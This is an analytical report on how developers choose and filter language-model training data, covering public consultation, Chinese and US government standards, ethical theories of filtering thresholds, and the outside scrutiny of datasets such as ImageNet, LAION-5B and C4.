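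Disagreement among raters also needs checking. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), which tests whether models' answers are appropriate in Arab cultures, examines the 50 answers on which raters differed most. Some answers received scores ranging from 1 to 5. In a few cases, the extreme score contradicted the rater's own written explanation, and the researchers counted it as a mistake. A reviewer who collects only "keep" and "remove" votes can't tell mistakes from real disagreement, so she should also ask for a one-line reason with each vote.

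| Evidence | What people judged | Use for judging data selection |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues, Sap and colleagues | Social media posts and comments | Direct for toxicity filters |
| *Global MMLU* | Exam questions | Partial, because the raters classified items but did not select them |
| PRISM | Model replies | Indirect, mainly for post-training |
| GlobalOpinionQA, Pothugunta and Lalor | Survey questions | Indirect, because they compare opinions with model answers |
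| *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* | Model replies | Indirect |

### Collective Constitutional AI

A developer can ask the public to propose rules instead of asking whether they agree with the developer's own. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked approximately 1,000 American adults how a chatbot should behave. The sample roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe the project in *Collective Constitutional AI*.

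Participants used Polis, an online tool on which people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The software grouped people who voted alike, and the researchers chose statements with support in every group and turned them into principles. They then trained one model on these principles and another on principles Anthropic had written. The two sets shared about half their ideas. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's principles showed less bias on nine social dimensions, such as age and disability.

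The project shows that a developer can use public input in training without an obvious loss of quality. It provides less evidence about curation, because the principles shaped only post-training data and nobody asked the participants which web pages the model should have learned from. The researchers also decided which statements to start with, which to exclude as irrelevant and how to reword the rest. Selecting statements that every group supported left out the subjects on which Americans disagree, where a developer most needs guidance.

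OpenAI ran a similar exercise in 2025, which also covered only model answers and not the selection of training data. It asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to assess answers and compared their views with its Model Spec. It reported broad agreement and changed some passages of the Spec where people had disagreed.

A developer could adapt the method to filters. Participants would propose rules such as "keep first-person accounts of illness even if they contain explicit words", vote on them, and then apply the winning rules to 40 real pages. The last step would show whether people who support the same rule interpret it the same way.

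### China's list of harmful content

A government can spare developers this work by writing the list itself, as China has done. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) sets out 31 risks in five categories. It took effect on 1 November 2025. It is formally a recommended standard, but it supports the registration of AI services with the authorities, so companies have good reason to follow it.

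| Category | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violation of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion of state power, harming the national image, promoting violence or pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age, occupation or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets |
| Violation of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, endangering someone's health |
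| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless content, for example in medical information |

The first four categories define the "illegal and unhealthy information" that developers must filter out of training data. An appendix describes how assessors should check the result.

| What the assessor or developer checks | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source, before and after collection | A random sample of unspecified size | No more than 5% illegal or unhealthy |
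| Filtered data, by hand | At least 4,000 items each for text, images, audio and video | At least 96% acceptable |
| Filtered data, by software | At least 10% of the data of each type | At least 98% acceptable |

The standard also calls for a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, with at least 200 for each risk in the first category and 100 for each in the second. These minimums total 2,500, so developers choose how to distribute most of the list.

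A companion standard covers only training data. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University translated a 2024 draft as *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, but had not found the full final text when it published the translation. According to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Data Security Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-training Standards*, the version adopted in April 2025 requires developers to attach source information to every data sample, which would make it much easier for an auditor to trace a page.

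This rule gives an auditor more to count than most others do. It allows up to 160 unacceptable texts in a hand check of 4,000, and a sample of that size estimates the pass rate to within less than one percentage point. The check of sources is looser. A developer that examined only 20 pages from a website could accept the site even if one of them was bad, so a site with 10% bad pages would still pass about 39% of the time.

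The software check has a different weakness, which makes the hand check better evidence. The standard does not require an independent tool, so a developer can filter its data with a keyword list, test it with the same list, and score close to 100% whatever the list has missed.

These tests check only for bad text that the filter kept, not for good text that it removed. A developer could pass by deleting every page that mentions the human body. The standard does guard against excessive caution in model answers, with at least 500 test questions that a model should not refuse, including some about health and gender, but it has no equivalent for training data. The 5% rule can also remove a whole patients' forum because of spam in one section.

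If the imaginary patient's post could identify her, the standard would require her separate consent before a developer trained on it, because health information is sensitive. Many patients would welcome that rule, even though it would keep far more of their posts out of the training data than a toxicity filter would.

The patient would not learn much from the developer either. The standard's transparency section requires a public summary of the models and algorithms a service uses, its limitations, and the personal information it collects. It does not mention how the developer filtered its data. CSET's translators also doubt whether the stricter requirements can be enforced in a fast-moving and very competitive industry.

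### "Unbiased AI" in US federal contracts

The US government has set a standard for the language models it buys. President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) on 23 July 2025. It allows federal agencies to buy only models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. The second, "ideological neutrality", means that developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements in a model's outputs, according to AGORA's summary, *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government*.

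The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo of 11 December, tells agencies how to apply the order. They must obtain at least four things from a vendor:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarises how the vendor trained and tested the product
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report outputs that break the principles

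An agency that wants more information can ask about the vendor's pretraining and post-training, its system prompts and content moderation, and the methods and results of its bias tests. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* describes the overall effect as a duty to measure and disclose political bias.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to revise their purchasing policies. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* lists exceptions, including models under free, open-source licences and models that a contractor uses only for its own administration. The memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless the government extends it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*.

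These rules concern a model's outputs, and they affect data selection only through the documents a vendor hands over. A data card could reveal a toxicity filter, but a vendor can describe its training without giving thresholds or removal rates. The agency receives these documents and need not publish them. Hickok (2026), writing for the legal site Lawfare, criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. A vendor that evaluates itself can choose test questions on which its model looks balanced.

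### Easy to check and still contested

People can reject an official criterion even when it is precise and widely applied. Two assessors in China could agree on how many pages in a sample harm "the national image", but a historian could not judge from that count whether those pages should have been removed. CSET notes that "safety" in the companion standard includes censoring text that criticises Communist Party rule or shows China in an unflattering light. A high pass rate could therefore please the regulator but alarm a researcher who needs the model to provide information about a famine or a protest.

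The American rules use more neutral words, but they are contested too. The executive order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, so it defines neutrality partly by rejecting one side's programme. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reports that Trump said Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models". Supporters can reply that developers had already built in their own views and that the order restores the balance. A developer could see removing racist text to avoid discrimination as basic decency where a critic sees an ideological judgement, and counting documents cannot settle which of them is right.

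A developer that sells in both China and the United States can't satisfy both standards just by filtering out more data. An accurate account of a banned protest might count against a dataset in China, while a model trained without any account of the protest could fall short on historical accuracy in the United States. The developer can train separate versions or choose one standard. Either way, its transparency statement should name the standard it applied, because "we removed harmful content in line with official guidance" could describe opposite decisions.

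People can read and argue about official lists, which is an advantage over a developer's private judgement. The public had more say in some lists than in others, and a list from an elected legislature has more authority than one from a committee of agencies and companies. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei Cloud helped draft China's standard. Companies that must follow a rule know what is practical, but they also have an interest in rules they can easily meet.

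### Which public, and what if it is wrong?

Anyone who tests a filter against public opinion must first choose whose opinions to measure. The people affected include the model's users, the people who wrote the pages and the people the pages describe, and they may live in different countries. Averaging their views can misrepresent all of them. If 90% of people in one country would keep a page and 90% in another would remove it, the average of the two countries is an even split. The reviewer should therefore name each population and report its views separately, so that the developer can say which one it followed and people in the others can object.

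The method can discount a minority's views even within one country. If panel B, which failed the three-to-one rule, had the same rates of agreement but consisted of 18 parents and 2 former patients, its ratio would rise from 1.7 to almost 10 and it would pass easily. The parents would score about 0.9 for competence and the patients about 0.25, so the method would give the patients' answers little weight, even on pages about their own illness. The two groups' views would be exactly as far apart as before, but the method would treat the patients' disagreement as a lack of knowledge.

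Small panels make this worse. Romney and colleagues calculate that nine respondents with an average competence of 0.7 are enough to recover at least 95% of the answers with high confidence, if everybody shares one culture. But a random panel of nine has a 39% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up a tenth of the population. The reviewer should recruit enough members of each affected group to analyse each group separately before checking whether the groups agree.

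Support for an abstract value is also a poor guide to decisions about documents. Most people would probably agree that a model should not learn from obscene pages. But they might disagree about whether the woman's post about her surgery is obscene, or agree that it is explicit and still want to keep it. The two students who assessed 500 sentences for Stranisci and colleagues would have kept most of what the filters had flagged, although they presumably had nothing against removing toxic text in general. A developer that cites a survey on "harmful content" to justify a filter should therefore also publish what people said about pages the filter removed.

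Raters who judge pages one at a time can't easily see that a filter removes thousands of similar pages, each of which might look dispensable. Showing them a group of removed pages together, along with the removal rate, would give them a better idea of what the model loses. The reviewer would have to paraphrase private posts first.

A whole population can also agree on something false. Romney and colleagues' method gave its only wrong quiz answer because most of the students believed that the star of the film *Spartacus* was named Burton. Factual mistakes are fairly easy to handle. For example, a doctor can check a medical page for accuracy before anyone votes on its value. Moral mistakes are harder. In a country where most people disapprove of homosexuality, a panel might approve of the word list that removed so much text about LGBTQ+ people from C4. The survey can establish only that people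 agree, and whether their agreement can justify a rule to those who reject it is a question for ethical theory.

Consulting the public costs developers little. If 120 people each review 40 documents at one minute per document, the work takes 80 paid hours. A panel that finds no consensus is still useful, because it stops the developer from claiming one.

The best response to most of these objections is to publish the disagreement. For the patient's post, an entry might read, "We asked 60 former patients and 60 parents of schoolchildren, and 48 of the patients and 30 of the parents would keep this page. Those against it mostly objected to explicit words. We kept pages of this kind because we gave more weight to the people whose experience they describe." From this entry, a parent could learn that her objection was common and why the developer overruled it, and a later reviewer could compare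 the figures with a new panel's if opinions change, though the entry doesn't prove that the developer was right.

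## Testing the values against ethical theory

Gabriel (2020) points out in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that studying what people do or believe is not enough to work out how they ought to act. A reviewer who has measured public opinion therefore also needs reasons for or against a curation criterion, and ethical theories differ on which reasons count.

A criterion passes a theory if the theory permits it on the known facts, and fails if the theory rules it out. Often the result is undecided because the transparency statement omits a fact needed to apply the theory. The result also depends on what else the developer could have done. For example, filtering with a word list may look acceptable if the only alternative was no filter, but indefensible if a better tool was available at the same cost.

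### One filter, three approaches

Suppose a developer wants a chatbot for the general public that does not produce pornography. The developer removes every training page that contains a word from a list of sexual words. As with the list used for C4, this also removes a lot of health information and LGBTQ+ material, including the imaginary patient's post about her breast surgery. The developer could instead use a classifier that takes context into account.

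| Pages removed | Word list | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Pornography, out of 1,000,000 pages | 900,000 | 850,000 |
| Health and LGBTQ+ material, out of 200,000 pages | 100,000 | 10,000 |

**Weighing consequences.** Under utilitarianism, the best-known theory of this kind, the right act is the one that creates the greatest happiness for the greatest number. The reviewer adds up the effects on everybody. The classifier saves 90,000 pages on health and LGBTQ+ life but lets through 50,000 more pornographic ones. It is the better choice if keeping a pornographic page is less than 1.8 times as bad as losing a page on health or LGBTQ+ life.

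That ratio is hard to estimate. A page affects people mainly through the finished model's answers, and losing it matters more if few similar pages remain. Developers already weigh consequences in a narrow way when they choose the filter with the best average test score, but an average can hide a serious loss to a small group.

**Justifiability to each person.** Under contractualism, a theory associated with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, a rule is unacceptable if somebody affected could reasonably object to it. The reviewer compares individual complaints and does not let many small ones outweigh a serious one. The strongest complaint against the word list might come from a gay teenager who gets poor answers about sexual health and has nobody else to ask, while the strongest against the classifier might come from a parent whose child receives an obscene answer.

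If the developer can protect the child another way, such as by training the model to refuse obscene requests, the teenager has good grounds to reject the word list. If it can't, the two complaints are closer, and careful reviewers may disagree about which is stronger.

**Rights and duties.** Gabriel describes rights as individual claims that resist aggregation, so some treatment of a person is wrong however much others would gain. Someone whose intimate pictures were published without consent has such a claim, and the developer must remove the pictures from the training data even if the model would learn something useful from them.

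A right to be included in training data is much harder to defend. The patient more plausibly has a right to keep her post out. LGBTQ+ people have a stronger claim against discrimination, and here the developer's purpose may matter. Many people would judge a filter that targets LGBTQ+ pages more harshly than one that removes them as a side effect. A developer that knows about the side effect and ignores an easy remedy has less of an excuse.

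A right to health information would support keeping more pages, but it is a positive right, which requires others to provide something. Gabriel notes that negative rights, such as the right not to be harmed, have much more global support than positive rights but leave many choices open.

| Approach | Facts it needs from the statement | When the word list fails |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences | Removal rates by topic, error rates, results for the alternatives, and tests of the finished model | The classifier does more good overall |
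| Justifiability to each person | Which groups lose most, what they objected to, and other ways to prevent the harm | Somebody bears a serious loss that the developer could have avoided at little cost to others |
| Rights and duties | The filter's purpose, how the developer handled consent, and removal rates by group | It discriminates, or leaves in material that violates someone's rights |

A reviewer using any of the three approaches would support removing child sexual abuse material and keeping an ordinary sex education page. The reviewer would also favour the classifier if it removed as much pornography as the word list at the same cost. The hypothetical classifier removes slightly less, so the verdict depends on how the reviewer treats the extra 50,000 pages.

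The approaches differ more sharply over the patient's post. A reviewer who weighs consequences has a reason to keep it, because it could help many future patients. If the patient never agreed to its use, a reviewer who starts from rights may want the developer to ask her or leave it out. A contractualist would compare her possible exposure with the needs of the next patient. A developer that calls its filter "ethical" should therefore say which of these considerations it gave priority.

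### How sure a filter should be

The developer also has to decide how much evidence of harm justifies removing a page. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that scientists make this kind of value judgement whenever they accept a hypothesis. No hypothesis is completely verified, so they must decide when the evidence is strong enough. That depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, people should demand more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

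Philosophers call this inductive risk, a term Carl Hempel introduced in 1965. Heather Douglas later extended the argument to choices of method and data (Karaca, 2021, *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*). A developer faces the same risk with every page, because a classifier only estimates whether the page is harmful.

Let *p* be the probability that a page is harmful, *H* the cost of keeping a harmful page and *L* the cost of losing an acceptable one. Keeping the page has an expected cost of *pH*, and removing it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*L*. The developer should remove it when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which is the same as:

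*p* > *L*/(*L* + *H*)

Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) derives a general version of this rule. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) uses the same formula to decide when a donated kidney should leave the normal order of allocation. Suppose a classifier gives the patient's post a 0.3 probability of being harmful.

| Value judgement | Threshold | The patient's post (0.3) |
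|---|---|---|
| Keeping a harmful page is four times as bad (*H* = 4*L*) | 0.2 | Removed |
| The two mistakes are equally bad (*H* = *L*) | 0.5 | Kept |
| Keeping a harmful page is a quarter as bad (*H* = *L*/4) | 0.8 | Kept |

Only the relative badness of the two mistakes matters, so nobody has to put an absolute number on the harm of obscenity. A reviewer can also infer this ratio from a published threshold. A threshold of 0.9 implies that the developer considers losing an acceptable page nine times as bad as keeping a harmful one. Elkan notes that standard classifiers implicitly use 0.5, so a developer that never changed the default has treated the two mistakes as equally bad, perhaps without meaning to.

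A word list doesn't assign probabilities, but the same reasoning applies to all the text it flags, taken together. Two students judged sentences for Stranisci and colleagues and concluded that 88.5% of the flagged ones should stay. If they were right, removing all the flagged sentences makes sense only if keeping a harmful one is at least 7.7 times as bad as losing an acceptable one.

The formula assumes that the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 60% of the pages scored 0.6 are harmful. *Cost-Aware Calibration of Classifiers* warns that classifiers' probabilities are often miscalibrated. If 1,000 pages on breast surgery all score 0.6 but only 100 are harmful, a filter with a threshold of 0.5 removes 900 acceptable pages along with the 100 harmful ones. A classifier may be calibrated across the whole web but not on a particular topic, so the developer should check calibration on each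 topic that matters.

Some classifiers rank pages correctly but give probabilities that are too extreme. For these, Elkan advises finding the right threshold by experiment instead of relying on the formula. The same advice applies to scores that were never probabilities, such as FineWeb-Edu's marks from 0 to 5. The developer would need people to label pages at each score to work out the cost ratio its threshold implies.

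*H* and *L* can also vary from page to page. If *H* = *L* for ordinary pages but losing an accurate health page is four times as bad as losing an ordinary one, the threshold should be 0.5 for ordinary pages and 0.8 for health pages. Using a single threshold for both means treating their loss as equally serious.

Elkan warns against measuring costs from different starting points. For example, a developer might count the same harm twice, as damage from keeping a page and as a benefit of removing it, which would double *H* and lower the threshold from 0.5 to 0.33. The simplest starting point is a dataset without the page. *H* is then the harm a harmful page would add, and *L* is the good an acceptable page would add.

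The formula also treats each page as a separate decision. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) distinguishes such decisions from those with a fixed number of places to fill. A developer that needs exactly one trillion tokens and takes the best-scoring pages is making the second kind of decision, so its statement should say that the threshold reflects the size of the dataset as well as any view about harm.

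People may never agree on one cost ratio. The kidney paper reports results for seven ratios between 0.1 and 9, though its main results use 0.5. A developer could likewise list the kinds of page it would keep at one ratio but not at another. If it would keep health pages at every plausible ratio, critics don't need to agree on which ratio is right.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey disagreed with Rudner, arguing that scientists should report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. Karaca recounts Jeffrey's example of a polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor deciding whether to vaccinate a child should demand more certainty that the vaccine is safe than a vet treating a monkey, so a scientist who only declares it safe or unsafe will serve one of them badly.

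The publisher of a dataset can follow Jeffrey's advice by releasing every page with its score, so that a school and a clinic can choose different thresholds. The developer of a model can't leave the choice to users, because it has already trained the model on one selection. Even the scores may contain value judgements. Rudner had already argued that reporting a probability means accepting that the evidence for it is good enough. For example, somebody decided which of a sexual content classifier's training examples counted as pornography and which as health advice.

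Karaca adds that modellers who assign weights to different errors during training also build value judgements into the classifier itself. Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in machine learning*, thinks some arguments that learning algorithms must contain values are too quick, but agrees that value judgements inevitably enter in practice. The practical conclusion for a transparency statement is much the same under either view. The developer should publish the relative error weights behind its threshold, or admit that nobody chose them. Rudner thought objectivity required scientists to be precise about the value judgements they make and those they might have made instead.

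### Fair procedures for people who disagree

Gabriel thinks that looking for the correct moral theory and applying it is the wrong response to moral disagreement. Each of the leading Western theories has strongly counterintuitive results in some cases or leaves too much open. Even someone who found the truth could not expect to persuade everyone else by evidence and argument, because reasonable people hold different beliefs about what is valuable. The philosopher John Rawls called this the fact of reasonable pluralism. A powerful developer that acted on one moral doctrine would impose it on people who reject it.

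Gabriel therefore looks for principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair, each for their own reasons. One method is Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Someone who might turn out to be the patient, the teenager or the worried parent would probably reject a filter that sacrificed one of them for a slight gain to the others. But they probably couldn't use the thought experiment to decide whether the threshold should be 0.4 or 0.5.

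Under Rawls's idea of public reason, arguments for a rule that binds everybody should not depend on a religion or a complete philosophy of life that others reject. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) draws on this idea to evaluate constitutions for AI models. Public reason would exclude "pornography is sinful" as a reason for the sexual content filter but admit "children use this chatbot". It would also admit "patients need honest accounts of recovery" as a reason to keep more pages.

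Public reason can therefore leave several options open. Rid's *Justice and procedure* shows this with an example from health care. A costly new chemotherapy gives about two more months of life to roughly 60% of patients who have no other treatment. One side wants to give these patients a last chance, and the other wants to spend the money on more effective treatments. Both arguments are acceptable as public reasons, but they lead to opposite decisions.

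Health services have long had to make such decisions. Daniels (2000), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, writes that some countries first set up national commissions to agree on principles, but the principles proved too general and unclear in practice. He recommends agreeing on a fair process instead. Daniels and Sabin (2008), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, set out four conditions for one.

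| Condition | What it requires | How a transparency statement could meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | The grounds for a decision are public | Publish the criterion, threshold, cost ratio and reasons |
| Relevance | Stakeholders can agree that the reasons are relevant | Explain the filter in terms of its effects on users, authors and the people described |
| Revision and appeals | People can challenge a decision, and new evidence or arguments can change it | Give a contact, a deadline for replies and a public record of the results |
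| Enforcement | Somebody ensures that the other three conditions are met | Name the auditor or regulator who checks that the developer answers challenges |

Under the publicity condition, the developer would have to tell the patients' group that one sexual word on its list is enough to remove a page. "It improved our test scores" would be a weak answer under the relevance condition unless the developer explained which tests it used and why they matter to patients. The group could then appeal, citing 200 removed pages, and ask the developer to try the classifier. An auditor would check that the developer read the pages and answered.

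Neither the EU summary nor the Californian statement has to offer such an appeal. A successful appeal would also take effect late, because the developer would usually have to wait for the next training run to restore the missing pages, whereas a health service can start paying for a treatment once it reverses its decision. The developer could sometimes add similar material in post-training. The statement should therefore specify when the next review will take place and which model a successful appeal could affect.

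Good evidence does not by itself satisfy the relevance condition. *Public involvement in the priority setting activities* evaluates a programme for managing waiting times in health care and finds the condition only partly satisfied. The programme's experts tried to base decisions on scientific evidence and other justifiable factors, but they never spelled out their rationales or applied them consistently, and no members of the public took part in the decisions. Engineers with sensible but unwritten reasons for a threshold would have the same problem.

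The framework was originally meant to cover private bodies as well as public health services, so it could apply to a private AI developer. According to *Accountability for Reasonableness as a Framework*, Daniels and Sabin proposed it in a 1997 article about health insurers. A more serious objection than the developer's private status is that an insurer has a defined group of members, while a web filter affects authors and users all over the world. The developer would have to decide and state whose objections it must answer.

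The framework also has theoretical limits. Charlton and DiStefano (2024), in *The ethical canary*, doubt that a just process is enough to produce a just outcome. They add that people disagree about what makes a process fair, and that critics see excluding religious reasons as itself a contestable moral position. Rid suggests a compromise in which principles of justice first rule out some options, such as unjustified discrimination by race or gender, and a fair procedure then chooses among the rest. For the sexual content filter, this would exclude a rule aimed at LGBTQ+ pages before anyone debated the threshold.

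### Whether declaring values helps the public

The publicity condition assumes that people are better off knowing the reasons for a decision. Philosophers of science disagree about whether that holds for the values behind research. Kevin Elliott, a prominent defender of openness, argues that it lets people with other values see how a scientist's judgements affected the conclusions. Readers of a transparency statement could similarly use a declared cost ratio to work out what the filter would have kept under their own priorities.

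In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, Stephen John uses the case of climate science to argue that scientists have no basic obligation to be open, transparent, sincere or honest. He worries that showing the public how experts produce knowledge may cause more confusion than understanding. People who imagine science as free of human judgement may reject a reliable finding once they see how scientists reached it.

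Similarly, if a developer publishes a cost ratio of 4 to 1, some readers may call its filter biased, while a rival that discloses nothing looks neutral. *Lying increases trust in science* reports that transparency increases trust when the news is good and reduces it when the news is bad. A high removal rate for LGBTQ+ pages is bad news, so an honest developer may lose trust by publishing it. The paper calls it problematic that lying is currently the best way to raise trust, and recommends teaching people that science is fallible.

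Moore (2018) compares John's position to medical paternalism. In a survey published in 1961, 90% of doctors who diagnosed cancer said they would choose not to tell the patient, partly because they feared, without evidence, that it would lead to suicides. Moore argues that experts often distrust the public, and vice versa. Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, also rejects John's view.

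John's argument is weaker when applied to AI developers. Climate findings come from a large community of researchers who check one another's work, so a non-expert can have good reason to trust the findings without seeing every judgement behind them. Few outsiders can check a commercial data filter, and its developer profits from being trusted. If a filter is badly designed, a transparency statement should lower trust in it. Still, the argument supports careful presentation, because a removal rate of 40% means little to most readers without an explanation of what the filter removed and how the alternatives performed.

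### What a theory can settle

Ethical theory is most useful for finding faults, such as inconsistency, that a developer would have trouble defending under any approach. Charlton and DiStefano suggest comparing an institution's stated policy with its individual decisions and treating persistent conflict as a warning. Agreement would not prove that the policy is right, since an institution can be consistently immoral.

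A reviewer can apply this test to thresholds. Suppose a developer removes pages with an estimated probability above 0.8 of being violent or above 0.2 of being sexual. If losing an acceptable page is equally bad in both cases, the developer has treated keeping a sexual page as 16 times as bad as keeping a violent one. There may be a good reason, such as a service for young children that already blocks violent answers in another way. But a statement that gives these thresholds and also says the developer treats all harmful content alike contradicts itself.

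Theory can also show that a reason is missing. "We removed harmful content" uses a moral word without specifying who would be harmed. Many official principles are no clearer. Gabriel cites a 2019 review of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found that they converged on principles such as fairness and privacy but differed substantially on what those principles mean and how to put them into practice. A developer that says it follows such principles still has to explain what they imply for a page about surgery.

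A reviewer can find ignored parties by listing everyone a filter affects and checking whether the developer's reasons mention each of them. If the statement discusses children, parents and advertisers but never mentions patients or LGBTQ+ people, the developer has probably not weighed what patients and LGBTQ+ people lose or answered their complaints. The developer may have a good answer, but nobody can assess it until the developer gives it.

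These tests can rule out a bad filter, but they seldom identify a single correct one. One reviewer might judge keeping a harmful page twice as bad as losing an acceptable one, which gives a threshold of 0.33. Another might judge the two mistakes equally bad, which gives a threshold of 0.5. If the patient's post scored 0.4, the first reviewer would remove it and the second would keep it, and both could give consistent reasons that take her interests into account.

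## Whether disclosure leads to public scrutiny

A reviewer who shows that a filter is unfair still has to get the developer to change it. Someone must first read the transparency statement, understand it and compare it with others. They then need a way to object, and the developer needs a reason to respond. If each of these five steps succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, only about a third of justified complaints would lead to a change.

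### What breaks each step

Suppose a developer discloses that a word list removed half of the health pages from its data, including the imaginary patient's forum post, and a patients' group wants the developer to use a better filter.

The group first has to find the statement. The EU has no official list of these statements, so members would have to search for it, as AI Accountability Lab did. The patient has little reason to look, because nobody told her that her post might become training data.

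Longer statements are harder to understand. Shen and colleagues give the example of American home loans, where 50 disclosure forms overwhelm borrowers and do not curb predatory lending. They expect a complete account of an AI model's data to overwhelm most people too. The ten fields proposed for each filter could have the same effect, since a developer with 30 filters would publish 300 entries. The developer would need to put a short summary before the entries.

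The group can judge a 50% removal rate better if it knows that a rival's filter removes 5%. Social media companies have published transparency reports since 2010, but *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) finds that the companies largely choose what to measure and how, so readers can't easily compare the reports. California's training data law doesn't prescribe a format either. The state's earlier privacy disclosures also lacked a prescribed format, and Shen and colleagues note that critics called them "functionally useless".

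The EU opened several complaint channels in August 2026, but none suits the patients' group. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), the public complaints tool excludes Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act, which set out model providers' duties, including the training data summary. A separate channel for those articles is open only to companies that build an AI system on someone else's model. A third lets people with a professional connection to a provider report that provider anonymously. The group could ask the maker of a health app to complain on its behalf, but the app maker would have to allege a breach of the law, and the law doesn't require fair filters.

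The developer may also have little reason to respond. Shen and colleagues point out that customers can pressure a company only if they have an alternative, and most developers train on as much of the internet as they can.

The threat of enforcement seems to have had more effect than criticism. In late 2025, Open Future compared what OpenAI, Google and Mistral had published about their data with the EU template and found that none of it came close to the required detail. Most filings came only around or after August 2026, when fines became possible. Help Net Security quotes Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, who expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

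### Four datasets that outsiders examined

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million labelled images, which academic researchers first released in 2009. They took the labels from WordNet, an older database of English words. The "person" branch had 2,832 categories, including slurs and labels such as "kleptomaniac" that nobody could verify from a photograph.

In September 2019, the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen published *Excavating AI*, an essay on the ImageNet dataset. They also launched ImageNet Roulette, a website where people could upload a photo of themselves and see how a model trained on ImageNet's categories for people labelled them. It spread quickly on social media. Within days, the ImageNet team announced that it would remove 1,593 of the categories, which contained about 600,000 images. The team said it had been working on the problem for a year,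 and it had already suspended downloads of the full dataset in January. The website may therefore have hastened the announcement more than it changed the decision to remove the categories. It also let people who would never open a dataset see how the labels could be applied to them.

The makers of 80 Million Tiny Images (2008) also used words from WordNet to collect pictures automatically from search engines. *Large Image Datasets: A Pyrrhic Win for Computer Vision?* (2020), by Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane, reported that thousands of the pictures were labelled with racial slurs. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology soon withdrew the whole dataset and asked researchers to delete their copies. The makers explained that the pictures were too numerous and too small, at 32 pixels wide, for people to check by eye.

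The makers of both datasets disclosed from the start that they used WordNet. Anyone who knew that WordNet contained slurs could have predicted the problem, but it didn't become a public controversy for at least ten years. Publishing a curation criterion therefore doesn't ensure that anyone will examine its effects.

LAION-5B, released in 2022 by the German non-profit LAION, consists of links to about 5.85 billion images with their captions. Developers used part of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. LAION also published a search tool and a score for how likely each image was to be unsafe. For a study published in December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory used the scores to find entries that might link to child sexual abuse images. He could not lawfully collect and view such images, so he compared the entries with digital fingerprints of known abuse images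 and worked with child protection organisations. He identified 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them.

LAION took the dataset offline and in August 2024 released a new version without 2,236 of the links. It could not recall the copies others had downloaded or change the models they had trained. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, note that the public learned of such images only because outside researchers could inspect the dataset. LAION had itself tried to detect illegal material, so a statement could have described its safety filters accurately and still given people false reassurance.

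LAION's openness helped one individual much less. In September 2022, Ars Technica reported that an artist who uses the name Lapine had searched LAION-5B through a website called Have I Been Trained? and found photographs of her face that her doctor had taken for her medical file. LAION's side responded that the dataset contained only links, so people should ask the website hosting a picture to remove it. The search tool gave Lapine clear evidence, but she had no way to make LAION act on her complaint.

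In April 2023, the Washington Post published an analysis of C4, the web collection whose word list removed a lot of text in minority dialects. InternetUA's *Таємний список сайтів, який стоїть за масивом даних ChatGPT* (2026), a Ukrainian translation, describes how the newspaper worked with researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and used categories from Similarweb, a web analytics company. The newspaper couldn't categorise about a third of the 15 million websites, mostly because they were no longer online. It ranked the other 10 million, which included pirate sites, personal blogs and political propaganda, by how much text each supplied. Readers could also look up any website.

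The analysis caused much debate but did not lead to a corrected C4, and developers kept using the dataset. In December 2023, the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement, using similar evidence. The newspaper told the court that its website was the third-largest source in a filtered English subset of a 2019 Common Crawl snapshot, a description that fits C4.

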